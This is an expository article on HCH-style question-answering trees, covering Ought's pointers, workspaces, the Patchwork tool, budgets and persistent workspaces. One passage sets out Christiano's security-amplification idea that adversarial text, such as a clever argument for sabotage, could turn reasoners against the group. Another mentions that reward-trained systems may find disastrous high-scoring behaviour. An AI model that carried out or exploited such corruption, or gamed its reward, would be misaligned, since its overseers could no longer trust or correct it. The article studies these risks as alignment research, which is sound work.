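# Pointers, workspaces and lazy evaluation in HCH-style question-answering systems

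## Trees of short-context reasoners and the limit on what a question can carry

An HCH-style system answers a hard question with a tree of reasoners. Each reasoner receives a question, works on it for a few minutes, sends smaller questions to other reasoners, and writes an answer from their replies. A single question can therefore lead to thousands of small tasks, and no reasoner has to do more than one of them.

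The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), the researcher Paul Christiano imagined a man, Hugh, who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. So Hugh can ask a copy of himself questions, that copy can ask another copy, and so on without end. HCH is short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

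HCH is an ideal for real systems to approximate. Nobody can build it, because it needs an unlimited number of perfect imitations of a person. Commenters on Christiano's post quickly found gaps even in the ideal. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work; the recursion ends only if he answers what he can and splits the rest into easier questions. If the questions never reach ones that someone answers directly, more than one system fits the definition. One commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes every Hugh who reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that the definition then has a class of solutions, and thought that ruling out a bad one would take separate work.

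*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the non-profit Ought, describes a finite version. H is a worker with 15 minutes per call, and *f*(*x*, *n*) is a procedure that solves a task *x* with at most *n* calls to H. With one call, the procedure solves only what H can solve in 15 minutes. With more calls, the Hs can work in sequence, each improving the previous one's partial answer, or they can form a tree, in which each H can ask further Hs sub-questions until the *n* calls run out. If the number of calls is unlimited, the tree is HCH.

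Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" The H at the top splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1, and asks:

| Sub-question | Answer that comes back |
|---|---|
| What is 300 × 5019? | 1,505,700 |
| What is 50 × 5019? | 250,950 |
| What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019? | 1,761,669 |

She then replies 1,761,669. A different H answers each sub-question, also with 15 minutes and the ability to ask sub-questions of her own. The H who gets 300 × 5019, for example, might ask for 3 × 5019 and add two zeros. To keep the tree finite, each H states how much of her remaining budget a sub-question may use. Ought also assumes, at least in theory, that answers come back instantly. Otherwise the top H's 15 minutes would limit the time of everyone below her.

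### Why alignment researchers wanted such trees

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an outline of Christiano's plan, starts from a trade-off in training. Developers can reward an AI system for results and let it discover its own methods. The system may then outperform people, but the reward only approximates what the developers want, and the highest-scoring behavior could be disastrous even if the approximation is almost right. Developers can instead train the system to imitate people, which is safer but keeps it roughly at the human level. A tree of short tasks seemed to avoid this trade-off. A person took or would endorse every step, the whole tree can do more than any one person, and its answers can later train a faster model.

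Large trees are too slow to run, so Christiano's plan trains models to imitate them. A person first trains a model to imitate her. She then answers harder questions with several copies of the model as assistants, which is *amplification*. Developers train a second model to give the same answers quickly, which is *distillation*, and copies of that model become her next assistants. If distillation worked perfectly, each round would add another level to the tree that the model imitates, and nobody would have to run that tree in full. Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program in which a network proposes moves, a search improves on them, and the network learns to predict the search's choices. The plan requires that both amplification and distillation preserve alignment, and that at least some people can solve arbitrarily hard problems by delegating.

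Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, ran the loop on five toy problems, using a hand-written algorithm as H instead of a person. In one, the model had to find where an element of a 64-item permutation ends up after *k* applications. To answer this for 2*k* applications, H asked where the element lands after *k*, then asked where *k* more applications lead from there. The models learned nearly as fast as models trained directly on correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H per problem, while direct training took tens of millions of correct examples.

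This is good evidence that the loop can be stable but, as the paper acknowledges, it is no evidence that people can split up real tasks. The trained model also does not keep the decomposition and may reach its answers in an entirely different way. That is awkward for anyone who wants every step to be one a person would endorse, since the endorsed steps are in the process that produced the training data.

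### Why each reasoner sees so little

If a person spends a month on a problem, most of her understanding stays in her head, where nobody can check it and no model can learn from it. In 15 minutes she can build up little understanding, and she has to write what she works out into a question, note or answer, so the record of the tree is close to a record of the reasoning. Ought also wants to limit how much of the record H can see at once to a fixed finite size, so that H's behaviour amounts to a finite policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible view.

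In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano argues for a very small view on security grounds. Some text, such as a clever argument for sabotage, might turn a helpful reasoner against the group. Showing that text to ten copies of the same person would turn all ten. But suppose even the simplest such attack is fairly complex. If the group breaks every question into pieces simpler than that attack, no member ever reads one, and the group is harder to corrupt than any of its members.

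To judge how simple the pieces would have to be, Christiano imagines drawing questions at random, with simple ones more likely to come up, and asks how many draws it would take to hit an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ draws would contain no attack, felt unsafe at 10³⁰, and did not know where between the two attacks would start to appear. These figures are intuitions, but he thought testers could check the lower one directly. He estimated that ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and that some deliberate selection would find attacks much faster than random drawing.

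He acknowledges that a group under this rule would have to translate a French sentence without any translator seeing all of it, which would make the translation worse. A designer therefore has reasons both to shrink the view and to widen it, and the published schemes differ a good deal in how large a view they allow.

When language models replace people, the limit exists whether or not the designer wants it, because a model can attend only to a bounded stretch of text, its context window. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) write in *Recursive Language Models* that output quality also falls steeply as prompts get longer, even well inside the window, an effect known as context rot. The window may hold far more than a person can read in 15 minutes, but some inputs still do not fit.

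### What plain text cannot carry

In the multiplication example, every question fits on one line. Ought also lists tasks such as reading a book and explaining why a character did something. A novel takes hours to read, but H has 15 minutes. If questions are plain text, the question has to include the novel, and no H has time to read it.

If questions are plain text, an H who has no time to read a book cannot divide it among a few hundred helpers either. The only way to send chapter nine to a helper is to write it out in the sub-question, and she has no time to copy out the whole book. Adding helpers does not change this, because everything they learn about the book reaches them through the H at the top. If she gets through only the first thirty pages, the tree will give the same answer for any two novels that share those pages.

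Sorting a list of a million elements is Ought's clearest example, because the task is easy to understand. A standard method splits the list in two, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by comparing one pair of elements at a time. Each step is trivial, and the recursive calls already form a tree. But at one element per second, H could read only 900 elements in her 15 minutes, and the whole list would take her eleven and a half days, so she cannot receive the list, pass on half of it, or return it sorted.

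Answers are limited in the same way as questions. Suppose H asks for an inspiring essay about architecture. Helpers could each draft a paragraph, but one of them must read all the paragraphs and write them out together, and then H must read the result. So an answer can be no longer than one person can write and another can read in the time they have, which might just allow a short essay but not a book.

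The name for this limit is *bandwidth*: how much text may enter or leave one workspace, where a workspace is the record that belongs to one question. It is easy to miss, because recursion does remove a different limit, and a very large one. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied a language model that can call itself. A call opens a fresh context that holds only the sub-question. When the model finishes there, it discards its working and passes just the answer back to the context that made the call. They proved that if each context may grow in proportion to some size *S*, such a model can solve any problem that a conventional computer solves in time exponential in *S*:

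$$\mathsf{TIME}(2^{O(S(n))}) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}(O(S(n)), \infty, \infty)$$

Here *n* is the length of the input, RM stands for what recursive models can solve, and the two infinity signs mean that the theorem puts no limit on the depth of the calls or on the total amount of text. The theorem requires *S*(*n*) to be at least *n*, because in the proof every context contains the entire input, plus some notes whose length grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Recursion therefore greatly reduces the space needed for working, but each context must still have room for the whole input. Yang and colleagues note that when the answer is hidden somewhere in a long input, recursion helps only once the relevant text is in the context, or if the model has some other way to fetch it.

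Christiano and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in 2018. They gave the example of a hundred-page design document with a short question about its largest risks. They proposed letting H look at small parts of the document as needed, hoping she could split the question into others that depend on smaller and smaller parts. The toy problems worked this way. H never saw the whole permutation, but could ask where a single element goes and immediately get the correct answer. This is enough when there is one large object that every H can consult from the start. It does not obviously help when the tree produces large objects along the way, such as a half-sorted list or a draft essay, and one H has to pass them to another.

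Designers have tried three ways to let H work with an object too large for her to read at once. A summary gives her a shorter text but loses whatever the summariser left out. Retrieval gives her the few passages that a search finds, and she has to trust that the rest did not matter. A pointer gives her a short name for the object, which she can pass on without looking inside, and she opens only the parts she needs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) usefully treats summaries, retrieval and recursive calls alike as rules for choosing what a model reads at each step.

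How well each one works depends on the task. If a single scene explains what the character did, a good search may be all that H needs. For the million-element list, summary and selection are both useless, since every element has to appear in the result. Summarising assumes, as Zhang and colleagues point out, that some early details can safely be forgotten to make room for new ones. They also note that an agent with a search tool can fetch passages only until its window is full, and then it has to start summarising. A pointer loses no information, but an H who holds a pointer to a book has not yet read any of it.

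A commenter on a post by Paul Christiano asked for the hardest problem that ten levels of people could solve if each person had one day to think and could put ten questions to the level below. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree might start out knowing no calculus and work its way up to general relativity, at least if its members could pass pointers to one another, though he added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was also less optimistic, objecting that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. Pointers don't directly address that objection, because they can give everyone in the tree access to a whole calculus textbook but can't give anyone more than a day to study it.

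## Pointers: passing a large object without showing it

Ought describes a scheme in which H writes her questions and answers as *messages*, which are pieces of text that can contain pointers to other messages. A pointer can stand for a number, a list or a whole book.

To create a pointer, H puts square brackets around part of what she writes. For example, she can ask:

> What is [300] * [5019]?

The H who gets this question sees:

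> What is #1 * #2?

She knows that she has to multiply two numbers, but not which two. She can pass a pointer on, for example by asking "Is #1 equal to 1?" Somebody else then looks at the number. If the answer is yes, she can reply with #2, and the correct product goes back up the tree although she never saw either number. To see the second number, she gives the command "view #2" and 5019 appears. She can also put the pointers in a new message, such as "the list that starts with #1 and continues with #2", and use it in her next question.

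Expanding a pointer reveals only one layer. Ought's *Patchwork*, a small command-line program for trying out such trees, has an example in which someone asks whether this list is sorted:

> [[a] [[b] [[c] [[d] []]]]]

The H who receives the question gets one pointer to the whole list. When she expands it, she finds two more, one to the first letter and one to the rest of the list. She needs four expansions to see both *a* and *b* and make her first comparison. In *Patchwork*, an H can expand only the pointers she can see, so she can view an object only if she has received a pointer that leads to it.

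Answers can contain pointers too. An H who wants an essay about architecture can ask for an outline, give each heading to a different helper, and reply with a message that combines the pointers to their sections. She could send back a whole book this way without reading any of it. That gets around the limit on answer length, but it means nobody has checked whether the chapters contradict each other.

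In a talk in May 2018, Ought observed that pointers and short time limits lead people to work more like a computer program. Suppose H is asked to "Apply #1 to every item of #2", where #1 is an instruction in English and #2 is a list. H asks whether #2 is empty. If it isn't, she asks for its first item and for the rest, which come back as #3 and #4. She asks one helper to apply #1 to #3 and another to apply #1 to every item of #4, then replies with a list made of the two results. She never finds out what #1 says, and her steps are the same whether it is "translate into French" or "find the spelling mistakes".

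Ought credits the idea of nested messages to Christiano's earlier proposal, *annotated functional programming*. Christiano later extended the idea to let messages also contain pointers to agents. In *Patchwork*, a pointer may stand for an unfinished answer.

### The shape of the stored object

A pointer to a million-item list is no longer than a pointer to a single word. The work needed to reach a particular item depends on how the list is arranged.

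The simplest arrangement is a *linked list*, in which each message holds one item and a pointer to the rest. To reach the last of a million items, H expands a million messages, following the pointer from each one to the next. In a *balanced binary tree*, each message holds two pointers, one to each half of the items, and each half is divided the same way, down to single items. Every expansion halves the number of items left. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty expansions can narrow a million items down to one, and a further expansion shows that item.

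| Expansions so far | Items still ahead in the linked list | Items left in the chosen branch of the balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 999,999 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 999,995 | 31,250 |
| 10 | 999,990 | at most 977 |
| 20 | 999,980 | 1 |

At one expansion per second, an H reaches the last item of a balanced tree in 21 seconds. With a linked list, she gets through 900 items in her 15 minutes. She can pass the next pointer to someone else, but reaching the end this way takes a chain of 1,112 people. They have to work one after another, because the pointer to item 901 appears only in the message that holds item 900.

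The balanced tree helps only if H can tell which branch to take. To find the 700,000th item, she only needs each message to give the range of positions in each half. To find a customer by name, she needs the items to be in alphabetical order, with a note at each fork of where the alphabet divides. Without that order and those notes, she has to search the whole tree instead of following the twenty-step route.

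When every item matters, the balanced tree takes as much work as a linked list but finishes sooner. One of Ought's examples adds up a linked list of numbers one at a time. A million numbers need 999,999 additions in either arrangement. With the linked list, each sum has to wait for the sum of everything after it, so the questions form a chain a million deep. With the balanced tree, two helpers can add up the two halves at the same time, and their helpers can do the same, so the longest chain is only about twenty questions.

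Someone also has to build the balanced tree. Converting a linked list into one means visiting every item at least once, which is worth doing only if several questions about the list will follow. The designer can choose the arrangement in advance for an object that comes from outside, but when the Hs produce an object while working, one of them has to choose its arrangement, with only a few minutes to guess how people she will never meet will use it.

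With pointers, the tree of questions can sort the million-item list by splitting and merging, because the H at the top can pass on each half without reading it. The whole sort takes at most about 19 million comparisons, and nobody has to look at more than two items. At one minute per comparison, that would take 36 years of round-the-clock work. Ought accepted procedures that took a great deal of work as long as every step was correct, because it planned to replace them with trained models.

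Ought's example for text is a novel represented as a linked list. The question is "Summarize the book #1". H expands #1 and gets "Who is John Galt?", the opening sentence of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, together with a pointer #2 to the continuation. Expanding #2 gives her the next sentence and a pointer #3. This structure makes it possible to give a book to someone who has no time to read it, but it is a very inefficient way to read one. If the novel had 30,000 sentences, H would need 30,000 expansions to reach the last.

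A table of contents works better. If the first message lists the chapters by title, each with its own pointer, H can send chapter nine to a helper in one line, which plain text did not allow. Ought adds that pointers can take other forms, such as arrows on a screen that lead to the previous and next pages, although there the new page replaces the old one in H's view.

Chapter titles don't help much with a question such as why the protagonist crashed the car, because they are unlikely to indicate where the reason is. H can ask a helper about each chapter and get back a paragraph on each. It is harder to know whether she can understand the crash from those paragraphs, and the way the book is arranged doesn't determine that.

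### Why objects never change

In Christiano's scheme, nobody can change a message once it is written. If H asks a helper to sort #1, she gets a pointer to a new list, #2, while #1 still refers to the unsorted one. He bases this rule on what a designer can reasonably ask of H.

H's job is to return the answer that will be most helpful to whoever asked, and she can try to do that with nothing but the question in front of her. Suppose she could also overwrite objects, and a thousand Hs held pointers to a list of exam scores in order of candidate number. One H sorts the list in place to find the median. Another then looks up candidate 3 by reading the third score, and gets another candidate's score. Both acted reasonably given what they could see. To avoid the error, the first H would have needed to know who else was using the list and what they expected of it.

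Programmers deal with this by agreeing on which parts of a program may change which data, and these agreements differ between programs. Christiano points out that in a tree of Hs, any such agreement would have to be part of H's behavior from the start. The designer would therefore need a single agreement that suits every task. "Answer accurately and helpfully" can serve as one, as long as H affects others only through its answers. Ought similarly argues that if a change can reach distant parts of the tree without going through the H who asked the question, it is no longer clear what H is supposed to do.

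The argument is about how simple H's instructions can be. It does not show that a system with changeable objects could compute any less, and Christiano grants that at first sight many models of computation would serve equally well. He sees no other with comparably simple instructions, but he does not prove that none exists, and he asked readers to suggest alternatives. Still, the exam mix-up is a familiar kind of bug in ordinary software, and an H who sees only one question would have difficulty preventing it.

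Although objects are fixed, making an altered copy can take few new messages, because the copy can reuse most of the original. To replace one item in a balanced tree of a million, the Hs write a new message for the item and one for each of the twenty levels above it. These 21 messages point to the old ones for everything else. In a linked list of a million items, replacing the first takes one new message, but replacing the last takes a million, because every earlier message leads to the one being replaced.

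Reasoning is harder to reuse than data. Suppose H asks a question and realises, after a large tree of work has grown beneath it, that she should have worded it differently. Since she cannot edit the old question, she can ask a new one and attach a pointer to the record of the earlier work, which the new helpers can open to pick out what still holds. Ought thought this would need more development before it was as convenient as editing the question. The developers wrote that they should reconsider allowing real edits if fixed objects could not imitate them well.

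### When the outside world changes

Ought suggests giving H a function that looks things up in Wikipedia or Google. This is probably acceptable if the information changes slowly enough to be treated as fixed while the tree runs. A conversation with a user is different, because every message changes the situation. If a thousand Hs could all write to the user, their messages would interfere with each other. A computer that keeps the changes earlier Hs made has the same problem.

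Ought's first solution is a new kind of pointer that nobody can copy. Suppose &1 stands for the line to the user. If H passes &1 to a helper, she loses it. If she sends a message through it, she uses it up, and the user's reply comes with a new pointer, &2, for the next message. So only one H can talk to the user at any moment, and the messages have a definite order. If H passes the pointer to a helper, she must get the latest pointer back with the helper's answer to continue the conversation herself.

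This keeps to the rule that objects never change, since &1 and &2 stand for the conversation at two different moments. But it weakens the reason for the rule, because a tactless question from one helper will affect what the user tells everybody afterwards. The effect can spread only along the path the pointer takes, though, and an H who hands over &1 at least knows that she has done so.

The second solution keeps all interaction with the outside world out of the tree. The top-level question includes a pointer, #1, to a transcript of the conversation and asks for the next message to the user. The tree produces one message, something outside the tree sends it, and the user replies. The system then reruns the whole tree on the same question, with #1 now pointing to the longer transcript. Helpers who open the transcript may now act differently, while the others can do exactly what they did before.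 If the system needs to keep a plan between messages, the question can also include a pointer to the system's current state and ask for the next state as well as the next message.

This is the cleaner of the two solutions because no H ever interacts with anything that changes, but it repeats a lot of work. If each reply takes a tree of 10,000 steps, fifty replies take 500,000 steps, and most of them may be the same from one reply to the next. Ought proposes tracking which parts of the tree depended on the new text and redoing only those.

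Neither solution helps if the relevant facts change while the tree is working. For example, a tree that takes a week to answer a question about share prices will give an answer based on week-old prices.

### Running any program, and finding the right one

A tree of Hs with pointers can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, given enough steps. Ought gives two arguments for this. The first relies on the system's similarity to the programming language Scheme. The textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* shows how to write a Scheme interpreter in Scheme itself. Ought thought the Hs could probably follow the same method without much trouble, at least for the part of the language that never changes a value, and could then run any program written in that part.

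The second argument uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a long tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. A rule might be: "In state 3, reading a 1, write a 0, move right and go to state 5." Each H carries out one step. She doesn't need to see the whole tape, because her question contains the symbol under the head and two pointers, one to the tape on the left and one to the tape on the right. Each side of the tape is stored as a linked list that starts with the cell nearest the head.

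To apply the rule above, H expands #2, the tape on the right, and finds "1, then #3". She then asks what the machine will eventually output from the new position:

| | In the question H receives | In the question H asks |
|---|---|---|
| State | 3 | 5 |
| Symbol under the head | 1 | 1 |
| Tape to the left | #1 | [0, then #1] |
| Tape to the right | #2 | #3 |

The second question is as short as the first, however long the tape is. The new left-hand tape is a new message that contains the old tape unchanged.

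The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compared trees with and without pointers in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. With plain text only, H has a strategy that solves every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in time exponential in some power of the question's length. With pointers, she has a strategy for every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some program always answers correctly in finite time. These are lower bounds, so either kind of tree might be able to solve more.

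Plain text can reach exponential time, even though no H can read a tape that long, because nobody has to write the tape down. An H can ask which symbol is in a certain cell at a certain step, and even the step number 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. Another H works out the answer from a few similar questions about the previous step. The method fails once the step numbers are too long to write. This fits with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, in which recursion with bounded contexts also reached exponential time.

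Nobody can run an exponential-time computation in practice, so the gap between EXP and R matters less than the number of questions. In the plain-text strategy, a question about the machine's state leads to three questions about the previous step: one about the state and two about neighbouring cells. Each question about a cell leads to another about the state one step earlier, so the total at least doubles with every extra step. A 30-step calculation takes about 30 questions with pointers, but more than two billion in plain text unless the system stores and reuses answers.

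The universality argument requires H only to look up a rule and copy a few symbols, so it would work equally well for a tree of people who had no idea what problem they were solving. That should worry anyone who wanted the tree because a person endorses each step. Every H in a simulated Turing machine can apply her rule correctly while the program as a whole does something none of them would approve of. Ought raises a similar concern about large trees in general, where a failure might go unnoticed because no single action looks like a mistake.

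The argument also assumes that someone already has the program. No such program is available for explaining a character's motives or investing $100,000 to do the most good. Ought says that if a tree cannot solve a problem, the reason is that people working on short tasks could not come up with the necessary program together, not that the tree can't run it.

With pointers, H can try to solve a problem using a method she doesn't understand. She can ask "What approach should we take to problem #1?", get back a pointer, #2, to a method, and then ask for the result of applying #2 to #1. With a bigger budget for the first question, the method may be far better than anything she would have thought of. She can also ask how best to look for methods. But each person who answers these questions also has only 15 minutes.

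Ought's example of judging whether one sentence contradicts another illustrates how hard the search could be. A person who knows the language can answer without breaking the question down. To build a procedure that also works for languages none of them know, people have to break the judgment into very small tasks, perhaps starting with how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of every pair of phrases in it. Ought expected the resulting computation to be intractable if run directly, and finding the right breakdown to be substantially harder than judging the sentences.

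## Workspaces: what one reasoner sees and can do

The system keeps a *workspace* for every question in the tree, which holds the question, H's notes, the sub-questions she has asked and pointers to their answers. H sees a *context*, a snapshot of the workspace with some pointers expanded and the others closed. She chooses one *action*, such as asking a sub-question, and the system then produces a new context that includes the result. If H takes seven actions to answer a question, she sees seven contexts from the same workspace.

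Because contexts are fixed, two functions are enough to describe how the system runs. H is a function that takes a context and returns an action. The *transition function*, *T*, is the software's part. It takes a context and an action and returns the contexts that come next:

$$H:\ \text{context} \to \text{action} \qquad\qquad T:\ (\text{context},\ \text{action}) \to \text{set of contexts}$$

The system starts with a context for the top-level question, applies H and then *T*, and does the same with every resulting context. If H expands a pointer, *T* returns one new context in which the pointer's contents are visible. If she asks a sub-question, *T* returns two contexts: hers with the sub-question added, and the first context of a new workspace for whoever answers it. If she replies, her workspace needs no further context, and *T* saves the reply where the H who asked the question can find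 it.

H is *stateless* in this picture, meaning that her action depends only on the context. Real people may act differently from one another in the same context, and one person may act differently on different days. Ought still made the assumption when it designed Patchwork, because the program could then repeat an earlier action when a context recurred, without consulting anyone.

### A session in Patchwork

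Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote Patchwork in 2018. Ought (2018) wanted a small program in which to work out the foundations for a later web app with many users and a lot of automation. A context in Patchwork has four fields:

| Field | What it holds | Open at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | A pointer to an earlier workspace | No |
| Question | The question to answer | Yes |
| Scratchpad | H's notes | Yes |
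| Sub-questions | Each sub-question, with pointers to its answer and to the workspace that produced the answer | Only the sub-questions |

An open question shows its text, but any pointers inside the text stay closed. Patchwork displays a closed pointer as a dollar sign with a label. The first sub-question is `$q1`, its answer is `$a1`, and the workspace behind the answer is `$w1`. Other pointers just have numbers. An open pointer appears in square brackets with its contents, so `[$1: hello]` means `$1` contains the word "hello".

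H has four commands. She can `ask` a sub-question, `unlock` a pointer (Patchwork's word for expanding it), or `reply` to the question. The fourth command, `scratch`, replaces all her notes with new text, so she has to copy anything she wants to keep into the new text.

Suppose a user asks whether the linked list a, b, c is in alphabetical order. The scratchpad stays empty throughout, and the session in the top workspace could go like this:

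| Context | The question as H sees it | Sub-questions | H's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the list `$1` sorted? | none | `unlock $1` |
| 2 | Is the list `[$1: $2 $3]` sorted? | none | `unlock $2` |
| 3 | Is the list `[$1: [$2: a] $3]` sorted? | none | `unlock $3` |
| 4 | Is the list `[$1: [$2: a] [$3: $4 $5]]` sorted? | none | `unlock $4` |
| 5 | Is the list `[$1: [$2: a] [$3: [$4: b] $5]]` sorted? | none | `ask` Is the list `$3` sorted? |
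| 6 | As in context 5 | Is the list `$3` sorted? Answer: `$a1` | `unlock $a1` |
| 7 | As in context 5 | Is the list `$3` sorted? Answer: `[$a1: yes]` | `reply` yes |

In context 5, H sees that a comes before b, so the whole list is sorted if the part that starts with b is sorted. She passes that part on in a sub-question, using a single pointer. If the list had started with b and then a, she could have replied "no" immediately. Context 7 appears only after somebody has answered the sub-question.

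The `ask` in context 5 also opens a second workspace. Pointer names are local, so the object that the first H knew as `$3` can appear there as `$1`, and the opening question is "Is the list `$1` sorted?", as in context 1. The H in this workspace goes through the same seven steps with b and c, and asks whether the list containing only c is sorted. That question opens a third workspace, where H unlocks the list, unlocks the part after the first item, finds it empty and replies "yes" without looking at c. The whole check takes 7 + 7 + 3 = 17 actions.

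That is a lot of work for a list that anyone could check at a glance, but every context would still fit on a line or two if the list had a million items, because each H opens only what she needs for one comparison. Patchwork has no command for closing a pointer, so an H's context grows with every page of a book she opens. To get a short one, she has to ask a sub-question, which starts in a fresh workspace.

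### A different person for every step

In context 6, H has to wait for an answer that the people below her may need hours to produce. If she resumes when it arrives, she will have had hours to think about the problem instead of 15 minutes. Ought considered two ways around this. H could write a simple program in advance to combine the answers, but then no person would look at them before the workspace replied. Or a different person could take over each time an answer comes back. Ought preferred the second option and thought it could probably go further, by giving each person the full 15 minutes to choose a single action.

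Anything the first person had in mind but did not write down is then lost. This doesn't matter in the list session, because whoever gets context 6 needs only the two letters and the sub-question, and can see them all. It matters more with the novel in which the protagonist crashes a car. An H who has read paragraphs about several chapters may suspect that the driver's brother is lying, and ask where he was that night. Her successor will see the question and the answer but not the suspicion, and may not know why she asked.

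H can write her suspicion in the notes, but writing takes some of her time and reading takes some of her successor's, and she can write down only what she is aware of thinking. In Relay, a trial in which programmers took ten-minute turns at the same problem, Ought (2018) found that it seemed to help if people spent part of their turn simplifying the problem for the next person. Doing this leaves even less time to work on the problem itself.

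The record contains everything people learned about this particular problem that could have affected later steps, but not the education and habits they bring to every context, which also inform their answers.

Follow-up questions raise a similar difficulty, because they seem to need a helper who remembers the conversation. In *alba*, Christiano's code for a proposed training scheme, a workspace is a sequence of messages, and H can send a further message to an agent she has already consulted. Agents, like data, never change. If H asks agent @7 a question, the reply comes from a new agent, @8, who remembers the exchange. H can continue the conversation with @8, but if she writes to @7 again, it will have no memory of her first question.

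People cannot return to an earlier state like this, as software can, so Ought proposed giving each message to a different person, who would read the earlier exchange in the workspace and try to continue from there. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, which outlines the system the organisation considered most practical, leaves out such conversations. People with so little time do not build up much private understanding, so a pointer to an agent is little more useful than a pointer to what the agent wrote.

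### Editable workspaces

Patchwork lets H rewrite her notes, but the list of sub-questions can only grow. Other designs let her overwrite the sub-questions too.

Ought illustrates the choice between an append-only workspace and one with labelled slots using the question of how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. H has asked for the volume of a dime and got 0.34 cubic centimetres. She has also asked for some ways to approach the problem and got a pointer to a list of five. Now she wants somebody to try all five. In the append-only workspace, this request goes below the other two. In the workspace with labelled slots, she can put it in slot A, where it replaces the question about the dime and its answer.

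Overwriting keeps the workspace short enough for the next person to read. But if someone overwrites an answer, such as the volume of a dime, the next person won't know it, or that anyone has already asked for it, and may ask again. Someone working alone would have remembered. An append-only workspace avoids this problem, but on a long task it eventually contains more than anyone can read in the time available.

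Workspaces could also consist of free text that H edits as she likes, which Ought favoured for people. Imitating these edits with software is harder than having it fill a slot with a command and its result. Ought was inclined to ignore this problem at first and build something that worked well for people, although the larger plan depended on automating their work later.

### Workspaces that stay open

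In Patchwork, a workspace is finished once H replies. The H who asked can use the answer immediately, but nobody can improve it. If the H at the top makes a bad mistake, the final answer is wrong, and a mistake lower down can have the same effect if the people who use the answer aren't careful.

Large trees make this worse. If each person makes a serious mistake 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a tree of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one. H can reduce her responsibility by doing very little and delegating the rest, but she still has to choose sensible sub-questions and make clear how far others can rely on her answer.

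Ought described *persistent* workspaces, which stay open after the first reply. A workspace for "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" might begin with the answer "I don't know". One person adds two sub-questions, about the number of households and the number of cars per household. The answers are 130 million and 1, so someone changes the reply to 130 million. Later, someone revisits the second sub-question and corrects the 1 to a 2. The system passes the new answer up and marks the workspace above as *stale*, meaning that somebody needs to look at it again. The next person there changes the reply to 260 million, which may in turn make the workspace above that one stale.

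Changes can also travel downwards. If someone rewords the sub-question to ask about cars and vans, the system marks the workspace that answers it as stale. Each visitor has to make only one small improvement, or pass if she can't think of one. This is why Ought chose persistence for its practical design, after finding question-answering difficult without it.

This conflicts with the rule that objects never change, since a pointer to an answer can now lead to different things at different times. Unlike in the exam-score mix-up, though, people find out about the change, because the system marks the workspaces that depend on it and a person decides what to do at each one. A small correction deep in the tree may therefore require someone to visit every workspace on the way to the top, even if it makes no difference to the final answer.

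It is also unclear how much persistence helps correct mistakes. A visitor can correct an answer only if she can tell from one workspace that it is wrong, and she may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ought asked whether repeated improvement could make a growing tree more reliable, but left the question open.

The system also needs a way to decide which workspace to visit next. If workspaces close when H replies, the system only has to continue with those that are ready for another action. If they persist, every workspace in the tree could benefit from another visit, and each H sees only one workspace, so she can't choose between them. Ought thought that visiting them all in turn might be enough in theory, but that a better order could save a lot of work in practice.

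By December 2018, Ought thought the most natural long-run approach was to have the tree itself assign workspaces to people, by answering questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" But answering that question also takes workspaces, so scheduling work on those requires some simpler rule.

### Dividing a budget

Without a limit on the number of steps, the tree may never finish. Patchwork has no budgets, so Ought had to add a check to stop the program from repeating actions forever. Budgets would make the check unnecessary, as long as every sub-question gets a smaller budget than the question above it. Even if each H passes on her question unchanged, the budget falls each time. If the first question gets 100 steps and they can only be divided into whole steps, the chain can be at most 100 questions long.

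When a sub-question uses less than its share of the budget, H gets the rest back. For example, with a budget of 100 steps, she might allow 40 for a sub-question. If the answer takes 25, she still has 75 for everything else. Ought took this scheme from Christiano's code.

H has to set the limit before she knows how hard the question is. Suppose she has 100 steps to spend on three sub-questions that will turn out to need 5, 5 and 60. If she asks them all at once and divides the steps equally, each gets 33, which is too few for the hard one. If she asks them one at a time and the easy ones happen to come first, she has 90 left for the hard one. Asking one at a time makes better use of the budget but is slower, because people no longer work in parallel.

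People also have to decide when to stop. An H with 20 steps left could use them to check her answer or return them in case somebody else needs them more, but she can't see what anyone else is doing. Ought ran into this problem in trials of its web app Mosaic, where each workspace had a time budget. Participants proposed rules about whether to use up the time or return it, but by the end of 2018 they still didn't all follow any one rule consistently. Ought also considered basing budgets on how much a better answer would be worth, but someone would then have to estimate that too.

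Persistent workspaces make budgets more complicated. Ought's best guess, in which it had little confidence, was to start each sub-question with a small budget and increase it later if the answer seemed worth improving. Each increase would mark the workspace as stale, so that someone would return to it and use the extra steps. In any design, a visible budget also prevents the system from reusing actions between contexts that differ only in their budgets.

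### Asking questions about the computation itself

*Reflection* is a way to look for failures that no single H would notice in a large tree of workspaces. In Ought's version, H gives the command "reflect" and receives a pointer, #1, to the whole tree. She can't read the tree, but she can ask others about it, as she would about a book. She might ask what the people in #1 spent their budget on, or whether any of them searched through more than a million possibilities.

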